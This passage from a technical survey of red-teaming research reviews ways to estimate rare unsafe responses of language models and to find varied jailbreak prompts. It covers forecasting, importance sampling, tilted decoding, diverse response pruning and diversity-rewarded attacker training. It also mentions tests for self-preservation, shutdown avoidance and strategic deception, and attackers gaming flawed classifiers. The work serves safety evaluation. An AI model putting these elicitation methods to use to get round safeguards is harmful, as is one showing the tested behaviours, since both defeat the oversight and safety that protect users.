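Errors grow as the forecast extends further beyond the measurements. If the second measurement had been about three times as high, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been six times as high.

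The main experiments used requests for information about making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A model not trained to refuse such requests wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues sent these to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, using versions of both from before and after post-training. They made forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

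A second group of experiments used about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions developers give a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The baseline for both groups was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and therefore depends mostly on ordinary queries. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

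| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances: share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous substances: chance of at least one failure, with one response per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Multiple choice: riskiest system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Multiple choice: share of system prompts above a 50% threshold | 1.0 | 4.1 |

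Even when each query is unlikely to cause a failure, the chance of at least one failure can be high over many queries. Jones and colleagues forecast this chance for up to 500,000 queries.

The forecasts clearly beat the baseline, but their average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, and 86% when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

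Most of the results on dangerous substances use the probability of one fixed sentence or key word. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers estimated elicitation probabilities from 100 responses per query, or 500 where failures were rare. The forecast's average error for the riskiest query was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest value in the test would remain the highest. The error is small partly because 100 samples can only reveal probabilities of around 1% or more, which leaves less room for error. When the riskiest query's elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

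Jones and colleagues acknowledge that with only ten scores, a forecast depends on which queries happened to be in the test. They also acknowledge that a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. They assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, which fails if attackers adapt or users find new uses for the model. They tested no deployment more than 1,000 times larger than the test, so a forecast for billions of queries remains unchecked.

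### Making rare responses likelier and correcting for it

Importance sampling can estimate a small elicitation probability with less compute. The tester draws responses from a second model, the proposal, which gives unsafe answers more often. The tester then gives each unsafe response y an importance weight, P(y)/Q(y), where P(y) is its probability under the original model and Q(y) is its probability under the proposal. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of responses drawn is an estimate of the original model's failure rate. This estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every unsafe response that the original model can.

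Suppose a model gives one particular unsafe answer with probability 0.1% and otherwise refuses, while the proposal gives that answer half the time. In 100 samples from the proposal, about 50 are unsafe, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 50 × 0.002/100, or 0.1%, and its standard error is about a tenth of that. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 responses for the same precision.

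The method can also give a badly wrong estimate, for example when two unsafe answers, A and B, have a combined probability of 0.1% and the proposal makes A common but B even rarer than before.

| Answer | Original probability | Proposal probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | 50% | 0.001 |
| B | 0.05% | 0.005% | 10 |

In 99.5% of tests with 100 samples, B never appears and the estimate is about 0.05%, half the true rate. In nearly all the others, B appears once, which adds 10/100 to the estimate and raises it to about 10%, a hundred times the true rate. The average over many tests is correct, but the standard error is more than twice that of ordinary sampling. A tester who repeated the test five times would probably get about 0.05% each time and see no sign that anything was wrong.

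Long responses make this worse because the weight is a product over all the tokens. If the proposal makes every token of one 200-token answer 5% more likely and every token of another 5% less likely, their weights differ by a factor of about 500 million.

Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to make refusals less likely. To keep the importance weights under control, they mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's and can switch to the original model after the first few tokens. After the switch, the proposal and the original model give each token the same probability, so the weight stops changing. They use a tenth of the queries to choose the combination of steering strength, mixture and switching point that best matches the original model's own harmful responses.

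They tested this on 313 harmful requests and five open models. When sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, compared with 1.6% under greedy decoding. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about the method's accuracy for probabilities far below one in 10,000. The estimate of one in eight million for the original wording is well outside the range they could check.

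Importance sampling also does not correct a grader's false alarms. In the example with one unsafe answer, a refusal has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. If the grader wrongly flags a single refusal among the 100 samples, that error adds about 2 percentage points to the estimate, twenty times the true rate of 0.1%.

Liu and colleagues use weighted ensemble sampling, which generates many responses in parallel from the original model, without a proposal model. It pauses at intervals to copy the responses that seem more likely to end in failure and drop some of the rest. Suppose 100 partial replies start with a weight of 0.01 each, and at the first pause 98 look like refusals and two do not. The program might continue with 50 copies from each group. The 50 refusals share a total weight of 0.98, and the 50 non-refusals share 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If five of the non-refusals end as unsafe answers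 and none of the refusals does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues group the partial replies by the model's internal representations, which can indicate early whether a reply will be safe. They prove that the estimate is correct on average for any grouping, although poor grouping makes it less precise. The weights always add up to 1, so no single response can have a weight of 10. But the program can only copy promising beginnings it has already sampled, so if none appears, the estimate may still be zero.

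Wu and Hilton studied a related problem, in which decoding is greedy and only the prompt is random. They estimated how often very small transformers, with one to four layers, would output particular tokens whose true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling over prompts was the most accurate method. A second method, which fitted a distribution to the model's activations and extrapolated into its tail, was less accurate but still beat ordinary sampling. It also needs no example of the failure, which is useful if failures are too hard to find.

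### BLOOM-WILT

To repair a model, a developer needs examples of its failures as well as their probability. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) collects such examples by making rare behaviour more likely. It extends BLOOM, an auditing tool in which one language model reads a description of a behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, talks to the model under test and rates each conversation from 0 to 10.

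Their extension, WILT, changes both sides of the conversation. The auditor revises its strategy after seeing how earlier conversations scored. On the other side, a component called LogitTilt combines two next-token distributions from the model under test. One is its ordinary distribution, P. The other, P′, comes from the same model with instructions to show the behaviour. The tilted probability of each token is proportional to

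P(token) × P′(token)^β

where β sets the strength. If a token has a probability of 1% under P and 99% under P′, and a single alternative has the rest, β = 1 raises the token to 50%. LogitTilt also blocks any token whose ordinary probability falls below a minimum, so that the response stays plausible for the unmodified model.

Skapars and Manino tested four open models of roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters (Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen 3.5 4B and Gemma 4 E4B) for eight behaviours. These were racial bias, political bias, reinforcing delusions, encouraging self-harm, dangerous medical advice, strategic deception, self-preservation and, as a harmless control, bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations. Each combination of model and behaviour used 100 scenarios with three exchanges each. WILT scored higher than ordinary BLOOM with the same computing time in 30 of the 32 combinations.

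The largest published increase was for self-harm encouragement in Qwen 3.5 4B, where the average rating rose from 51% to 100% of the maximum. LogitTilt alone raised it to 99.5%. With ordinary BLOOM, Qwen appeared more than 30 points safer than Llama on delusions, self-harm and medical advice, but with WILT the two were equally unsafe.

These percentages are average severity ratings, not failure rates. Skapars and Manino also report the probability that the unmodified model assigns to each token of the responses, which was no lower with WILT than with ordinary BLOOM. For Qwen and self-harm, the geometric mean per token was 40% with WILT and 27.5% with BLOOM. That suggests the text is natural, but it does not measure the failure rate, which is the total probability of all the unsafe replies. At 40% per token, a particular 100-token reply has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰, and ordinary safe replies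 are individually just as improbable.

A better indication of rarity is the number of ordinary samples needed for the highest-rated one to match the average rating of a single tilted sample. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. For Qwen, tilting raised the ratings for political bias and self-harm by similar amounts (48 and 44 points), but matching the tilted ratings took 63 ordinary samples for political bias and 898 for self-harm. A high rating under tilting therefore does not mean the behaviour is common.

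A tester could in principle use importance weights to estimate a failure rate from tilted samples, since LogitTilt calculates each token's probability with and without the tilt. However, the estimate would leave out every unsafe response that contains a blocked token, because the sampler never draws those responses and weighting cannot recover them. The tester would also have to use all the samples, whereas these experiments selected one per scenario, partly for its high rating.

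### What works on a closed model

Many commercial services return only text. This rules out activation steering, which needs the model's weights, as well as LogitTilt and the versions of forecasting that use token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and responses.

RareTrap generates prompts from random numbers, using the vocabulary of a small open model, and ranks them by how severe the response is. It starts with 1,000 prompts, keeps the most severe tenth, makes small changes to them to get a new set that is at least as severe, and repeats. Each round reaches a region a tenth as probable as the last, so three rounds reach one in 1,000. A test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort measured severity by output length. After three rounds, about a third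 of the responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a response that long was about 0.03%. This took 3,700 queries. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3% after 1,900 queries.

Eshra and colleagues stress that these probabilities apply to their artificial prompts, not to real use. With the open models, generating the prompts from a different vocabulary changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The method also requires a graded measure of severity, such as length. If a grader only separates refusals from unsafe answers and the first 1,000 responses are all refusals, RareTrap cannot identify a worst tenth to keep.

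| Approach | What it needs | What it gives | Usable with text-only access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound of 3/n | Many representative queries | A limit on the failure rate | Yes |
| Forecasting by Jones and colleagues, from samples | Representative queries, 100 or more responses to each | Risk across many more queries | Yes |
| The same, from token probabilities | Representative queries, probabilities for text the tester chooses | The same, for a fixed text | No |
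| Importance sampling by Angell and colleagues | Model weights | Failure rate for each query | No |
| Weighted ensemble by Liu and colleagues | Internal representations | Failure rate for each query | No |
| BLOOM-WILT by Skapars and Manino | Full next-token distribution | Examples of failures | No |
| RareTrap by Eshra and colleagues | A graded measure of severity | Probability under artificial prompts | Yes |

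An outside tester who wants to forecast real use of a closed model can therefore only sample repeatedly. Sampling 100 responses to each of 1,000 queries means generating 100,000 responses, and the forecast still depends on whether the queries resemble those that users send. Developers have records of real conversations and full access to their own models, so they can combine representative queries with importance sampling. Realistic queries alone are not enough. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations like those of real users, also loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

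## Searching for different failures instead of more samples

Suppose a model gives one kind of unsafe answer to a prompt 2% of the time, another kind 0.1% of the time, and otherwise refuses. A tester needs about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer kind. Those samples will also include about 60 unsafe answers of the more common kind and more than 2,900 refusals. The repeats help estimate a failure rate, but a tester looking for new kinds of failure would do better to search for responses or prompts unlike the ones already collected.

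### Pruning responses before they are finished

Hajra and colleagues search for diverse responses to one fixed prompt with a method called Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS). PDPS starts 1,024 responses but finishes only a few. At each stage it extends every surviving response by a block of tokens, then keeps a smaller set whose members differ as much as possible. The table shows the schedule for ending with 16 responses of 512 tokens.

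| Stage | Responses extended | Tokens added to each | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 64 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 256 | 64 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 64 | 128 | 8,192 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
| Total | | 512 | 94,208 |

Finishing all 1,024 responses would take 524,288 tokens, so PDPS generates about 18% as many.

To choose which n partial responses to keep, the program looks for the set A that maximises

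(1/n) × Σ q(s) + λ × (average of d(s, t) over all pairs in A)

The quality q(s) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of response s, so fluent text scores higher than gibberish. The distance d(s, t) is the angle between the embeddings of responses s and t, which the program computes from the target model's internal states. The weight λ sets how much distance counts relative to quality.

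There are far too many possible sets of 256 responses to compare them all, so the program builds the set greedily. It repeatedly adds the response with the highest value of

q(s)/n + λ/(n(n − 1)) × Σ d(s, t)

where the sum runs over the responses already chosen. The resulting set is guaranteed to score at least half as much as the best possible one. At the start there is nothing to be distant from, so the program picks the response with the highest quality. On a prompt that the model nearly always refuses, this is probably a stock refusal, and the next pick is the response least like it.

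Hajra and colleagues set λ to 64. Because quality lies between 0 and 1, an increase of 0.016 in the average distance outweighs any possible difference in average quality, so the program selects almost entirely for distance.

A set of responses can have a high average distance and still contain near-duplicates. Suppose four partial responses remain: two refusals, a harmless change of subject and the opening of an unsafe answer. The refusals are 0.1 apart, and each is 0.6 from the change of subject and 0.9 from the unsafe opening. The change of subject and the unsafe opening are 0.3 apart. After choosing one refusal and the unsafe opening, the program would add the second refusal next, because its distances to those two total 1.0, compared with 0.9 for the change of subject. The program favours responses at the extremes, even when they are nearly the same as one it has already chosen.

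Early pruning, like refusal-gated decoding, relies on refusals opening in much the same way. It works less well when an unsafe answer opens with the same disclaimer as a hundred safe ones, because the program may discard most of the group before the unsafe answer starts to differ.

### How much PDPS gains over plain sampling

Hajra and colleagues tested PDPS on four open models: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 2 13B Chat, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 14B. They used 100 harmful requests from each of four prompt sets and set both temperature and top-p to 1. The other baseline was diverse beam search, which keeps groups of the most likely partial responses and penalises a group for choosing tokens that other groups have already chosen. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one unsafe response, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and prompt set.

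| Responses per prompt | Plain sampling | Diverse beam search | PDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45% | 43% | 83% |
| 64 | 70% | 61% | 96% |

Diverse beam search probably does badly because its penalty applies to single tokens, so it tends to produce rewordings of the same response. Strengthening the penalty made the results worse. On one combination, the average number of non-empty responses fell from 22 to 11 out of 64, and the success rate fell from 22% to 14%.

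The comparison with plain sampling matches the number of finished responses but not the computation. Sixteen plain responses take 8,192 tokens, while PDPS uses the 94,208 tokens shown in the table, enough for 184 plain responses. Plain sampling averaged 96.5% with 1,024 responses, and fitting a smooth curve to its three results gives an estimate of roughly 81% to 87% with 184. PDPS reached 83% with 16 responses, so it probably finds about as many failures as plain sampling would with the same number of tokens. Its advantage is that somebody has to read and grade only 16 responses instead of 184.

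The 64-response version of PDPS seems to save computation. It uses 106,496 tokens, enough for 208 plain responses, which would reach about 82% to 88% on the same curve. PDPS reached 96%, close to the result for all 1,024 plain samples. On Qwen 3 14B, it took 29% as long as generating 1,024 full responses when responses had 512 tokens, and 8% as long when they had 4,096. Pruning takes the same time in both cases, so it is a smaller share of the total when responses are long.

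Hajra and colleagues treat the success rate of 1,024 plain samples as an upper bound for PDPS, because any response that PDPS finishes could also have appeared among those samples. On one prompt set with Llama 2 7B, however, PDPS exceeded that bound. It succeeded on 77% of the prompts with 16 responses and 81% with 64, compared with 73% for the plain samples. Chance could easily explain the four-prompt gap, but it is a less likely explanation for the eight-prompt gap, which may come from inconsistent grading or some difference in the settings.

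Other details limit what the success rates mean. A single classifier graded every response. All the prompts ended with a fixed random suffix, added to make responses more varied, so the models were not answering the plain requests. Two of the four models date from 2023, and the largest has 14 billion parameters.

PDPS also requires access to the target model's internal states. Hajra and colleagues suggest that someone testing a closed model could compute the embeddings with a separate open model, but they have not tried this. The tester would also need a service that can continue a partial response, or some other way to prune responses early.

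### Are the extra failures different ones?

For each method, Hajra and colleagues measured how much the unsafe responses to the same prompt differed from one another. For Qwen 2.5 7B on one prompt set, the average embedding distance between responses was 0.47 with PDPS, 0.31 with plain sampling and 0.24 with diverse beam search. PDPS had the largest embedding distance for every combination of model and prompt set, though plain sampling sometimes produced more varied wording.

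PDPS selects responses for embedding distance, so a high score on that measure is partly a result of the selection method, even though the researchers used a different embedding model for the evaluation. Incoherent text can also increase distance, and one PDPS response that the paper gives as an example of variety is close to nonsense. The researchers didn't count the different types of unsafe response, so the results show a wider spread of unsafe text but not how many additional failure modes it contains.

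Hajra and colleagues also tested how useful the unsafe responses found by each of the three methods were for further safety training. They used these responses as negative examples and refusals as positive examples, then drew 64 plain samples per prompt from each retrained model. The share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response fell from 75% before the training to 41% with examples from diverse beam search, 36% with examples from plain sampling and 24% with examples from PDPS.

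They credit the variety of the examples, but PDPS also finds unsafe responses for more prompts, and usually more of them per prompt, so its training set was probably larger as well as more varied. Giving each method the same number of examples for the same prompts would separate the two effects. The paper does not name the retrained model or specify whether the test prompts were kept out of training. If training included them, the 24% may partly reflect memorised refusals.

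### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Automated red teaming commonly trains one language model to attack another. The attacker writes a prompt, the target responds, a classifier grades the response, and reinforcement learning makes successful prompts more likely. If the reward depends only on success, the attacker's best strategy is to find one prompt that works and repeat it. According to *Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025), attackers trained this way converge on a single output.

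Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed the process over 24 rounds of attacker training. In each round, the attacker, Qwen 2.5 14B, wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests. A prompt scored 1 if it succeeded and 0 if not, and the training compared each score with the average for its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / (group standard deviation)

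If only one of the 16 prompts succeeds, its advantage is nearly 4, while each failure gets about −0.26. The attacker then becomes much more likely to write prompts like the successful one. In the next round, repeating that prompt gets the same reward as succeeding in a completely new way, and is far easier.

The experiment ran three times, and the target, Phi-4-mini, also received safety training during the runs. Tava found that the average embedding distance between prompts written for the same request had fallen by 37% to 39% by the end. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the attacker's first prompt succeeded against the original target rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the drop in variety.

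The mix of strategies changed too. None of the untrained attacker's 20 successes presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. Prompts that did so made up 14% of successes in the first three rounds and 63% of the 5,616 successes in the last three. The narrowing varied between runs. One run ended with 79% of its successes in this family, while another divided its successes among four families, with 32% in this one.

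Part of the fall in distance comes from length, since the prompts grew longer and long texts tend to have closer embeddings. After a rough correction for length, the fall was 28% to 32%. Tava also chose to stop once the narrowing was clear, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The narrowing is convincing because it appears in all three runs, but its exact size is uncertain.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that updating the target only delayed the attackers' loss of diversity. By the 24th round, attackers had lost about as much diversity whether or not the target was updated.

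Detailed instructions seem to help more. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), each request to the attacker included a specific goal and a suggested way to disguise it. The trained attackers' successful prompts were only slightly less varied than the untrained model's, and more successful attackers tended to produce more varied prompts. But much of that variety came from the instructions, so someone or something other than the attacker had to supply it.

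### Rewarding prompts for being new

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds a bonus for randomness in token choice and a novelty score to the attacker's reward. The novelty score measures how much a prompt differs from the attacker's earlier ones in wording and meaning. Each time the attacker repeats a successful prompt, its novelty score drops, so its total reward falls.

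*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a weakness in how the curiosity method scores the novelty of a prompt's meaning. The method compares a new prompt with the average of all previous ones, and as the history grows, each addition changes the average less. Suppose an unusual prompt has an average similarity of 0.20 to a history of 10,000 prompts. After the attacker has repeated it 100 times, its average similarity is still only about 0.21, so the method still treats it as novel. DiveR-CT compares a new prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. After 16 repeats, all of those neighbours are copies of the prompt, so it gets no credit for novelty.

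DiveR-CT also replaces the reward for ever more harmful responses with a requirement that the average unsafe score reach a chosen threshold, such as 0.7. A multiplier on the unsafe score rises when the average is below the threshold and falls when it is above, and a fall leaves the attacker more room to pursue novelty. Zhao and colleagues argue that the difference between scores of 0.83 and 0.96 means little because the classifier that assigns them is imperfect.

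When all three methods succeeded with 87% to 89% of their prompts, the average embedding distance between successful prompts was 0.03 for the attacker rewarded only for success, 0.36 for the curiosity method and 0.38 for DiveR-CT. By this measure, adding a novelty reward increased diversity far more than refining that reward did. The main target was a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Against Llama 3 8B, the curiosity method's success rate fell sharply at its usual settings, while DiveR-CT adjusted its multiplier and was more successful and more varied.

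Novelty rewards can also disrupt training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports that adding a diversity reward sometimes produced a better and more varied attacker, but some runs collapsed.

### Sampling prompts in proportion to their success

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, drop the aim of maximising the reward. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each prompt y with a probability proportional to its reward R(y):

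π(y) = R(y) / Z

If one prompt has a reward of 0.9 and another 0.3, the attacker should write the first three times as often, whereas an attacker trained to maximise its reward would write only the first. The difficulty is Z, the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. Nobody can calculate it, and an ordinary GFlowNet has to estimate it during training, which makes the training unstable. Stable-GFlowNet compares prompts in pairs and minimises

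[log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂))]²

Z cancels out of both ratios. If this quantity is zero for every pair, the probabilities are proportional to the rewards.

Two filters deal with unreliable grading. One ignores pairs whose rewards are almost equal, since a small difference may be noise. The other gives no reward to prompts containing very improbable tokens. Toxicity classifiers often score gibberish at 0.2 to 0.3, and the attacker learns to exploit this flaw.

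Kwon and colleagues had each attacker write 1,024 prompts for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Successful prompts | Groups of similar successful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for success | 91.7% | 3 |
| The same, with a novelty reward | 36.8% | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming (an archive method) | 66.1% | 33 |
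| Ordinary GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The attacker rewarded only for success produced about 940 working prompts, which fell into just three groups. Stable-GFlowNet succeeded about as often, and its prompts fell into 134 groups. Much of the improvement came from the gibberish filter. In a separate test of an ordinary GFlowNet, replacing the usual method of keeping text natural with this filter raised the number of groups from 14 to 67. Adding the pairwise comparison raised it to 108, and also ignoring near-equal pairs raised it to 121.

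The novelty reward's poor result conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which the same idea greatly increased variety without reducing success. The two studies used different targets and measures, and in both, developers of a competing method tested the novelty reward as a baseline, so neither result settles how well it can work.

Stable-GFlowNet's lead is also much smaller on targets it was not trained against. Its prompts for gpt-oss-20B, a larger open model from OpenAI, formed 90 groups, with a spread of about 24 between runs. Prompts from an untrained attacker that had seen some examples formed 78 groups.

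### Archives, and who draws the grid

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) preserves variety by storing attack prompts in separate cells of a grid, with, for example, risk categories along one side and attack styles along the other. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains how the method fills the grid. The program picks a stored prompt and a cell, and a language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell. A judge model then compares the target model's responses to the new prompt and to the cell's current one, and the more effective prompt stays in the cell. A strong attack can replace only the prompt in its own cell, but it can still help fill others, because a prompt that works for one kind of crime may work for another after small changes.

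An empty cell in such an archive shows which combination has not yet produced a failure. Testers can also compare two models cell by cell if both were tested on the same grid.

The share of cells filled depends on the grid as much as on the model. Suppose a search fills all 100 cells of a grid with ten risk categories and ten styles. Coverage is 100%, even if no category covers cybersecurity. If the tester then adds an empty cybersecurity row, coverage drops to 91%, although the model hasn't changed. If the tester merges categories instead, one success can stand for several different problems. The Rainbow Teaming paper acknowledges that its categories are fixed in advance and that the size of the grid limits the number of prompts.

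Methods without a grid also depend on categories someone chose, because they use a classifier to decide what is unsafe. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their original classifier with one that covers more topics, DiveR-CT found cybersecurity attacks that had not appeared before. The target was just as vulnerable to these attacks in the earlier runs, but the attacker had not been rewarded for finding them.

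*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) forms its groups during the search, based on how similar the prompts' text is, so they can include kinds of attack that no one listed beforehand. However, the number of groups depends on the similarity measure and the cut-off, as it does for the 134 groups found by Stable-GFlowNet. A tester probably needs a fixed grid to compare models, but a fixed grid alone is not enough for finding unexpected kinds of attack.

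Kwon and colleagues' experiment shows that a narrow set of attacks can limit safety training. For each attack method, they trained a copy of the target model to refuse the prompts that method had found, then attacked every copy with every method.

| Prompts used for training | Success of Rainbow Teaming | Success of ordinary GFlowNet | Success of Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 93.8% | 92.6% |
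| Rainbow Teaming | 1.8% | 64.1% | 83.2% |
| Ordinary GFlowNet | 0.3% | 4.7% | 22.5% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.8% |

A developer who trained on the archive's prompts and then retested with the same archive would conclude that the problem was almost solved, although another method still succeeded with 83% of its prompts. Training on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts protected against all three methods. Their variety is a likely reason, but they also succeeded more often than the archive's prompts, which may have contributed. A model that refused everything would also do well in this table, so a developer should also test harmless prompts. In a similar experiment by Zhao and colleagues on their GPT-2 model, training on DiveR-CT's prompts gave the best protection, followed by the curiosity method's prompts and then those from the attacker rewarded only for success. The training did little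 harm to general ability.

### Searching prompts and responses together

Hajra and colleagues found a limit to searching only over responses when they tested Qwen 3 32B. Drawing 1,024 plain samples per prompt produced an unsafe response for only 56% of a set of 100 prompts. With 64 responses per prompt, PDPS produced one for 43% of the prompts and plain sampling for 15%. The researchers then added a few words to every prompt to invite a compliant answer. With this change, greedy decoding gave an unsafe response to 64% of the prompts, 64 plain samples produced one for 99%, and PDPS produced one for 100%.

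Changing the prompt made unsafe responses common enough for any kind of repeated sampling to find them, and careful selection succeeded on only one more prompt in 100. PDPS is therefore most useful when unsafe responses are rare but still appear among the first thousand or so response beginnings. It might still have found a wider range of failures with the altered prompts, which success rates don't measure.

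An attacker in training can also learn from several responses to each prompt. Kwon and colleagues evaluate a prompt by averaging the toxicity of five responses, so a prompt that gets two fully toxic responses and three harmless ones scores 0.4 and counts as a failed attack. *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) instead trains its attacker on the most toxic of several responses. If a prompt gets a toxic response 5% of the time, averaging gives the attacker almost no reward, while using the most toxic of ten responses gives it a high reward 40% of the time. The attacker can then build on prompts that so far only rarely get toxic responses.

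ToxiPrompt trains the attacker first for novelty alone and then for toxicity, with a gradually weakening penalty that keeps it close to the varied attacker from the first stage. Against Llama 3.2 1B, its prompts overlapped far less in wording than those of an ordinary GFlowNet (Self-BLEU of 0.03 versus 0.43), and the responses were more toxic on average (0.65 versus 0.57). Toxicity fell when training rewarded the average response to a prompt instead of the worst one. The scores come from a classifier built to detect abusive language, so they are weak evidence about politely worded instructions for something dangerous. Rewarding the worst response also means that a single false alarm from the classifier can make a harmless prompt look like a success.

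## Reasoning length: when more thinking makes answers safer or less safe

Testers can also change how long a model reasons before it answers. Longer reasoning makes some models refuse harmful requests more often and others less often. The result can reverse when the grader reads the chain of reasoning, or trace, as well as the final answer. Many services hide the trace and show users only the answer.

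### Ways to change the length

Some developers give their models an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. At the same setting, a model still writes more for some prompts than for others. Another way to control length is a token budget, which tells the model to use at most a certain number of reasoning tokens. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave Claude models and open models budgets such as 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, along with phrases such as "think harder". The models wrote more when given larger budgets, but the actual lengths matched the budgets only loosely.

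Someone who runs an open model can use budget forcing to set the length of its reasoning. When the reasoning reaches the budget, the software inserts the marker that ends it, followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer at once. If the model would end its reasoning earlier, the software replaces the marker with "Wait" so that the model continues. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used this method on 12 open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They also mention L1, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to control its reasoning length.

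These methods change more than the length of the reasoning. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) notes that an effort setting may also affect how a model corrects itself and applies its safety rules. Forcing a model to stop can cut off an unfinished argument, while forcing it to continue past the point where it would have answered makes it produce text that it seldom writes otherwise. Two studies that double the reasoning length by different methods may therefore get different results.

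### Why long traces and unsafe answers go together

When a model chooses how long to reason, the length depends partly on the prompt. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens of reasoning for clear prompts and gives unsafe answers to 1% of them, but writes 2,000 tokens for ambiguous prompts and gives unsafe answers to 20% of them. Long traces then end in unsafe answers 20 times as often as short ones, even if length itself has no effect.

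Jiang and colleagues found in *SafeChain* that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones. That alone is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning length, because a refusal takes only a sentence or two, while harmful instructions take many.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Attacks generally succeeded less often when the researchers requested more reasoning effort. But at every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases with reasoning of median length. Zaremba and colleagues think the model was stuck in unproductive loops in these cases. However, the attacks that cause loops may also be harder to resist, so the comparison doesn't show that the longer reasoning made them succeed.

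Gema and colleagues controlled for differences between prompts by sampling five responses to each question and ranking them by length. In one task, the model had to count two objects in a prompt that also contained irrelevant mathematics. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's shortest responses were correct about 70% of the time and its longest 30%.

Even this comparison doesn't show whether longer reasoning causes errors, because a model may reason for longer after it has gone wrong. When Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget themselves, R1 showed no such decline. Claude Opus 4 declined under both methods, from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, which is better evidence that longer reasoning caused the errors.

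### Clear rules and repeated attacks

Zaremba and colleagues mostly used tasks in which a violation is easy to recognise. In one, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a marked passage that the model was supposed to ignore. The attacker could write anything in that passage to try to make the model give a particular wrong answer. In another, the model read a web page with planted instructions to output a certain word. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The models had not been trained against these particular attacks.

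They also tried 35 known jailbreaks on each of 60 harmful requests and scored only the worst tenth of the responses to each request. Scores on this demanding measure rose almost steadily as the models reasoned more.

Forty human red teamers then attacked o1-preview at five effort levels without knowing which level they faced. At each level they continued until they had 20 successful prompts, which the researchers tried at the other four levels.

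| Requested effort | Prompts from other levels that succeeded | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

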